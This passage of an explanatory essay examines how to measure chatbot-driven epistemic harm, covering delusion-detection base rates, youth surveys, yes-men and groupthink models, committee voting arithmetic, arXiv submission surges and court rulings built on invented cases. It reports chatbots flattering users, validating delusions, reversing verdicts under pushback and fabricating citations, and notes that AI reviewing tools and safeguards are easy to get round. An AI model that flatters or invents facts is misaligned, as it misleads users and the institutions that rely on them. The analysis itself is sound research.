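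Users' ratings wouldn't reveal the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with Claude's feedback buttons, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is narrower, because it leaves out people like Ben and Carla. OpenAI also estimates that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. The company calls its estimates rough and warns that its risk categories overlap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The yearly total can't be calculated from a weekly figure alone, because the same people might show signs every week or different people might.

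### Why rare conditions are hard to detect

When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags people who don't have it. Suppose 700 of a million users, or 0.07%, have a chatbot-reinforced delusion. Assume also that a detector finds 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 630 | 70 | 700 |
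| Everyone else | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 10,600 people, but only 6% of them are true cases. A company that reported everyone flagged as a case would overstate the number of cases about fifteenfold. In a clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients had such a delusion, the same detector would flag 277 people, and 270 of them would be true cases.

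A company that knows how accurate its detector is can correct the total by subtracting the expected false alarms, about 10,000 in this example, and dividing the remainder by 0.89, the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. But if the company assumes the detector clears 99% of healthy users when it really clears 98.95%, it will estimate about 1,260 cases instead of 700. The company would have to test the detector on a very large number of healthy users to rule out an error that small.

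OpenAI's detector must have a lower false alarm rate than the one in the example, which would have flagged at least 1% of users. If 0.07% is the share of users OpenAI's detector flagged, then it wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of users. But even if it wrongly flagged only three users in every 10,000, they would make up about 43% of those flagged. Sharma and colleagues' 0.048% has the same weakness, since one false alarm in every 5,000 conversations would account for 300 of the roughly 720 they counted.

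How much false alarms matter depends on what the company does after a flag. If the chatbot only stops praising a theory and suggests that the user get some sleep, 94 unnecessary suggestions for every six useful ones may be acceptable. That error rate would not be acceptable if the company suspended accounts or called the police. Mehta and colleagues warn against using their own labels for diagnosis, screening or automated enforcement.

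### Asking people

Questionnaires come closer to measuring belief. The Peters Delusions Inventory has 21 items about unusual beliefs, and also measures the conviction, preoccupation and distress that go with them. Mehta and colleagues cite it to support the claim that these three features distinguish delusions that need treatment better than the content of the belief does. Ana would probably score high. Ben and Carla might score no higher than anyone else, since the inventory doesn't cover mistaken belief in a trading method. It could therefore help to separate delusion from ordinary persuasion and motivated reasoning, but a single score can't show whether a chatbot contributed.

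For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and kept 952 after checking the responses. They used a standard screening questionnaire for early symptoms of psychosis and a new 16-item scale of delusion-like experiences involving AI. Among the 846 who had used generative AI, 22% of those above the screening cut-off used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. In the first group, 17% agreed with the statement "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me", compared with 3% in the second.

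Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.40. Some of this correlation is expected because both ask about odd and suspicious thoughts, and someone who is generally suspicious will be suspicious of AI too. Agreeing with some items could also be reasonable. For example, 27% of the higher-risk group and 11% of the lower-risk group agreed that AI systems use user data to influence world events, which a person might conclude from reading about targeted political advertising.

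The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether heavy use increases symptoms or symptoms increase use. People above the cut-off were also no more likely than others to have tried AI at all. A score above the cut-off is only a reason for a fuller assessment. In this sample, 28% of people scored above it, far more than are likely to develop a psychotic illness.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 reports of harm. Raters found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those they also found that the chatbot had validated the belief. Validation may therefore not be the whole problem, although people in the other 52 cases may have left the chatbot's replies out of their accounts. Flattery was almost constant in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, which didn't depend on people's memory. Both the logs and the reports come only from people who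 think something went wrong, so neither can show how common the harm is.

Researchers have studied some parts of epistemic harm much more than others. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 articles. Of these, 36 were mainly about emotional or social dependence on chatbots, 15 about relying on them too much for thinking, and seven about "AI psychosis". The review had no category for evidence-responsiveness, although it distinguishes Ana from Ben better than most measures do.

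A survey could measure it at little cost. Researchers would ask people to name something a chatbot had convinced them of, or made them surer of, and to rate their confidence in it. They would then show each person a fair summary of the evidence against it, and ask for the rating again immediately and a month later. People like Ben should become less confident and stay that way. If someone's confidence didn't change, the researchers should first ask whether the person trusted the summary.

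## Measuring harm to institutions

An institution can become worse at correcting its mistakes even if none of its members would stand out in a survey like this. Epistemic harm to an institution, such as a court, journal, company or government body, is damage to the procedures it uses to form, check and correct its conclusions. These procedures include votes, peer review, audits and appeals.

An institution's conclusions can differ from what its members believe. A jury may acquit a man whom all twelve jurors think probably guilty, because the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Good procedures also compensate for people's faults. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe human judgement as slow and biased but held in check by the world, other people and institutions. They worry that a fluent chatbot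 answer makes checking feel optional.

"Delusion" applies to institutions only loosely. Doctors can ask a person about lost sleep or how sure they are of a belief, but they can't assess a company this way. A company may ignore three quarters of terrible results even while every director privately doubts the plan. Conversely, one director could have a delusion and do the company little harm because the others outvote her. The danger is greater if she runs the company and her staff, who need not be ill themselves, repeat whatever she believes.

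### Yes-men and shared denial

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how sensible employees can end up telling a manager what she already thinks. *Why Yes Men* explains the model in plain words. A manager needs to estimate some number, such as next year's sales. An employee can research it, and the harder he works, the better his estimate. The manager has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can reward him only for coming close to her estimate. This gives him a reason to work, since two good estimates of the same number should be similar, but also a reason to guess what she thinks. If his research points to 80 and he suspects she expects 120, he might report 100, and she would lose part of the information she paid him to find.

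Prendergast concluded that a firm may be better off giving up such bonuses so that its workers stay honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honesty. If they are right, yes-men are a sign of badly designed rewards, which a company can change.

Training a chatbot on people's ratings resembles Prendergast's model when the raters can't check the answers. A manager who turns to a chatbot because her staff flatter her may therefore get flattering answers from the chatbot too.

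People can also deceive themselves together when nobody's bonus depends on pleasing the boss. In Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), several people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. Each person's eventual payoff is:

U = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

Here θ is the value of the project, e is 1 if the person keeps working on it and 0 if they stop, ē is the average effort of their colleagues, and α is how much their own effort matters. Each person also feels better or worse today depending on what they expect to happen.

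Suppose bad news means the project is worth −£10,000 to each person, and α is 0.2. If a woman's colleagues accept the news and stop, she can accept it too and expect to lose nothing. If they carry on, accepting the news means facing a loss of £8,000 that she can't prevent. Ignoring it is then more tempting, even though carrying on will cost her another £2,000. Denial therefore spreads when it harms other people. When her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm benefits her, the bad news is easier to face, so denial tends to limit itself.

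Bénabou also showed that denial spreads downwards from leaders, because leaders' decisions affect their staff more than the staff's decisions affect them. This helps to explain why organisations protect whistle-blowers and appoint devil's advocates in advance, because once bad news arrives, everyone may prefer to silence the person who brings it.

The article's subtitle calls these beliefs "collective delusions", but the model doesn't assume that anyone is mentally ill. The evidence for the model is mostly indirect. Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market, so he relied on official inquiries and case studies. He also cited evidence from the 2008 financial crisis that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the market. The managers seem to have believed their own optimism.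 A chatbot could strengthen that kind of belief by giving every manager a plausible reason to ignore the latest figures.

### A committee of eleven

Suppose eleven people on a grants committee each judge an application correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from eleven. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives about a 92% chance that the majority is right.

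If all eleven members instead adopt the answer of the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time, the committee is right only 70% of the time, because its members all make the same mistakes. The committee is only slightly more accurate if five members follow the chatbot and six think for themselves. The majority is then right about 73% of the time, because when the chatbot is wrong, all six must be right to outvote the other five.

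A more accurate chatbot could improve the committee's decisions. If it were right 95% of the time, a committee that always followed it would make fewer mistakes than eleven members judging independently. But whenever the chatbot was wrong, all eleven members would vote the wrong way and nobody would object. Independent members would all be wrong on only about two applications in a million.

A chatbot that agrees with each member does a different kind of damage. The first vote is still right 92% of the time, since nobody has changed sides, but the discussion that follows corrects fewer mistakes. Suppose discussion normally corrects half of the wrong majorities and never overturns a right one, so the committee ends up right 96% of the time. If the chatbot makes everyone so sure of their own view that discussion corrects only one wrong majority in ten, the committee ends up right 93% of the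 time. An observer who saw a lively 7–4 split might think the committee was healthy, even though hardly any members were listening to each other.

Real chatbots mix the two effects. For example, Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot also brought people's views closer together. Members of a committee using such a chatbot might therefore disagree less but still share the chatbot's mistakes.

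### More papers to read

Dozens of experts ignored Allan Brooks's messages about his supposed mathematical discovery. That took them very little effort, but journals and research archives can't ignore submissions. According to *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide for people in Brooks's position, far more people have been fooled this way than have made a real breakthrough.

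The best figures come from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If the limit had no exceptions, at least 21,000 people must have submitted them, so a few prolific authors can't explain the rise.

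These counts don't show how many papers came from people whom a chatbot had convinced of a false theory. AI also helps competent researchers write good papers faster. In Kagan-Kans (2026), *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, physicists tested AI models on research problems whose answers they had never published. The problems would each take a leading physicist about a day, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. An editor who rejected every theory developed with AI would now turn away some correct ones.

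A person who submits a doubtful theory leaves most of the work of checking it to others. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026) imagines generating a convincing paper on gravity whose mathematics he cannot check, then uploading it for physicists to assess. He calls this "a request for work". The person who uploaded it could produce another twenty papers before anyone had finished assessing the first.

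Hahnel also gives the case for publishing more. If one set of 1,000 papers contains 100 useful ones and another set of 100,000 contains 1,000, the second set is worse on average but has ten times as many useful papers. That helps only if people can find them. Reviewers who can read only 1,000 papers, chosen at random, would find 100 useful ones in the first set and about ten in the second.

Extra work for reviewers harms an institution even if they still make every decision correctly, and enough of it can make their decisions worse. SocArXiv, a preprint server for social science, refused most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was partly meant to ease the pressure on moderators. Some of the papers it turned away were presumably sound.

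AI might also reduce the work of checking, as Hahnel points out, but the early results are mixed. In *We are in the era of Science Slop*, a physicist describes one attempt to check an AI-assisted physics paper with AI. Gemini 3.0 called the paper a breakthrough, then reversed its verdict as soon as the physicist pointed out earlier work. GPT-5.1 detected that the paper contributed nothing new, but none of the models detected that the paper's criteria didn't apply to the theories it discussed. Newer models are much better at physics, but a reviewing tool must also withstand authors who are trying to get past it. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that existing tools often don't.

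Penalties deter carelessness more than sincere mistakes. Authors who submit unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension from arXiv, but only on "incontrovertible evidence" such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). Someone like Brooks could check every reference and still be wrong about the theory. Chatbots could discourage some of these submissions. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of how chatbots respond to requests ranging from fraud to an amateur's innocent question about where to post a new theory of gravity. Spick, who studies low-quality papers linked to language models, thinks safeguards are easy to get round when developers make chatbots "agreeable" to keep users engaged.

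### Wrong decisions

It is harder to show that AI has corrupted an institution's decisions than that it has given reviewers more work. *Theoretical Physics Slop* warns that AI is already contributing incorrect ideas to published physics papers, and that these ideas pass peer review because they look technically correct. That would be a failure of the journals, but the warning doesn't show how often it happens, and peer reviewers also missed mistakes before chatbots existed.

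False claims can enter the scientific record without fooling a reviewer. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) recount in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it on a preprint server. Chatbots later described it as a real disorder to people who asked for medical information, even though no journal had accepted the papers.

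Courts provide clearer examples because a higher court can overturn a decision and publish its reasons. In 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial court had relied on two cases that don't seem to exist. The appeal judges suspected that AI had invented them. Later that year, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help prepare rulings the judges later withdrew because of errors.

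These courts failed to check invented facts, which has little to do with flattery. A chatbot might also convince someone that a hopeless legal claim is strong. That person would be much harder to identify, because every case they cited could be real and people brought hopeless claims before chatbots existed. If the judge dismisses the claim, the court has lost time but decided correctly. Researchers could compare how often judges dismissed claims from people without lawyers before and after chatbots became common, but they would still need the chat logs to know whom a chatbot had encouraged.

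Evidence about managers and officials is even scarcer, since companies and ministries rarely publish the advice behind a decision. OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a useful exception. Despite some testers' doubts, the company treated users' approval as a sign of quality, though a flattering model can earn approval without being any better. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, so it could still correct the mistake.

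Political leaders may be slower to correct themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that officials often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology when they could consult impartial experts. They could choose an AI adviser the same way. This is a reasonable fear, but it isn't evidence that a sycophantic chatbot has changed a government's decision.

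### Will everyone end up with a private reality?

Pollak and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, which they call atomisation. Communities of belief would break up into countless pairs of one person and one chatbot, each with its own standards for what counts as true. Institutions would then struggle to settle disputes, because the losing side in a court case or a scientific debate might not accept the same kinds of evidence. Psychiatrists would have a related problem, because they judge whether a belief is a delusion partly by whether the person's culture shares it, and there would be hardly any shared culture left.

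The paper offers atomisation as one of three possible futures and doesn't measure how likely it is. In the second, people form many small subcultures around ideas they developed with chatbots. In the third, laws and institutions adapt until people again share standards of evidence, or at least a way to map their disagreements.

The evidence in the paper fits the second future better than the first. It describes online groups whose members share a fascination with spirals, awakening and AI consciousness and confirm one another's ideas. These people started with private conversations, then sought company. Several of Brooks's friends also came to share his belief. If hundreds of millions of people use a few similar chatbots, persuasion should make many of their beliefs more alike. Sycophancy has the opposite effect, so the outcome depends partly on which effect is stronger. Researchers could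 ask heavy and light users the same factual questions every year and see whether the heavy users' answers became more varied.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning overall. They imagine AI systems that check claims as they spread, discuss a complicated issue for as long as someone wants, and earn trust by making accurate forecasts. They also assume that users prefer honest models, and so expect competition to favour them. That assumption is doubtful, because people in the sycophancy experiments often preferred a chatbot that agreed with them.

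The argument from track records is stronger, but it works best where people eventually learn the answer. An AI system that forecasts elections can build a record that anyone can check, but one that advises a minister on whether a war would be just can't. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that trust earned on checkable questions could extend to others. It might, but a chatbot could forecast elections accurately because developers can score its forecasts, and still flatter the minister about the war. Prendergast's yes-men also appear when nobody will ever learn the true number.

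MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people will respond to persuasive AI by becoming stubborn, and so ignore important new ideas that are true. An institution that protects itself by distrusting everything written with AI would suffer this harm. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn about the opposite response, in which people let AI do too much of their thinking and may lose the skills they need to check it. They want AI systems to make testable claims and show where their information came from.

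### What an institution could record

A committee could test whether a chatbot leads its members to make the same mistakes by having them judge old cases whose outcomes are now known. If two members are each wrong 30% of the time, they should both be wrong on about 9% of cases if their mistakes are independent, and on 30% if they both copy one chatbot. Mistakes also overlap because some cases are hard for everyone, so a second group should judge the same cases without the chatbot. The extra overlap in the first group's mistakes would measure the chatbot's effect.

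Other measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A unanimous vote may mean members copied the same answer or that the case was easy. A journal that retracts more papers may be publishing worse work or catching more of its mistakes, and a court whose decisions are rarely overturned may decide cases well or may have a weak appeal system. Independent experts could help by re-examining a random sample of decisions, including those nobody challenged. Review time is also useful to measure, because if reviewers spend longer on each paper but make no more mistakes than before, AI has added to their work without making their decisions worse.

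The table sets out what each process should do to these measures. These are predictions, and most institutions would probably show a mixture.

| Measure | Members adopt one chatbot's answer | A chatbot agrees with each member | Members share a wish | Reviewers have too much work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on cases with known outcomes | Members make the same ones | Scattered, as before | Mostly too hopeful | More, when reviewers rush |
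| Dissent before discussion | Falls | Stays the same | Falls, especially if the leader speaks first | Stays about the same |
| Majorities that discussion reverses | Few, because few people disagree | Few, although people disagree | Few, even after bad news | Few, for lack of time |
| Time spent on each case | Often falls | Little change | Little change | Falls as the backlog grows |

The easiest improvement would be to record each member's opinion and confidence before they consult a chatbot, after they consult it, and after the discussion. If the grants committee starts with a 7–4 split and votes 11–0 after consulting the chatbot, the chatbot has probably persuaded the minority. If the split is still 7–4 but average confidence has risen from 65% to 85%, the chatbot has probably been agreeing with everyone. A shared wish might already have influenced the first vote, so the committee should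 also ask a few outsiders with nothing at stake to judge the same applications.
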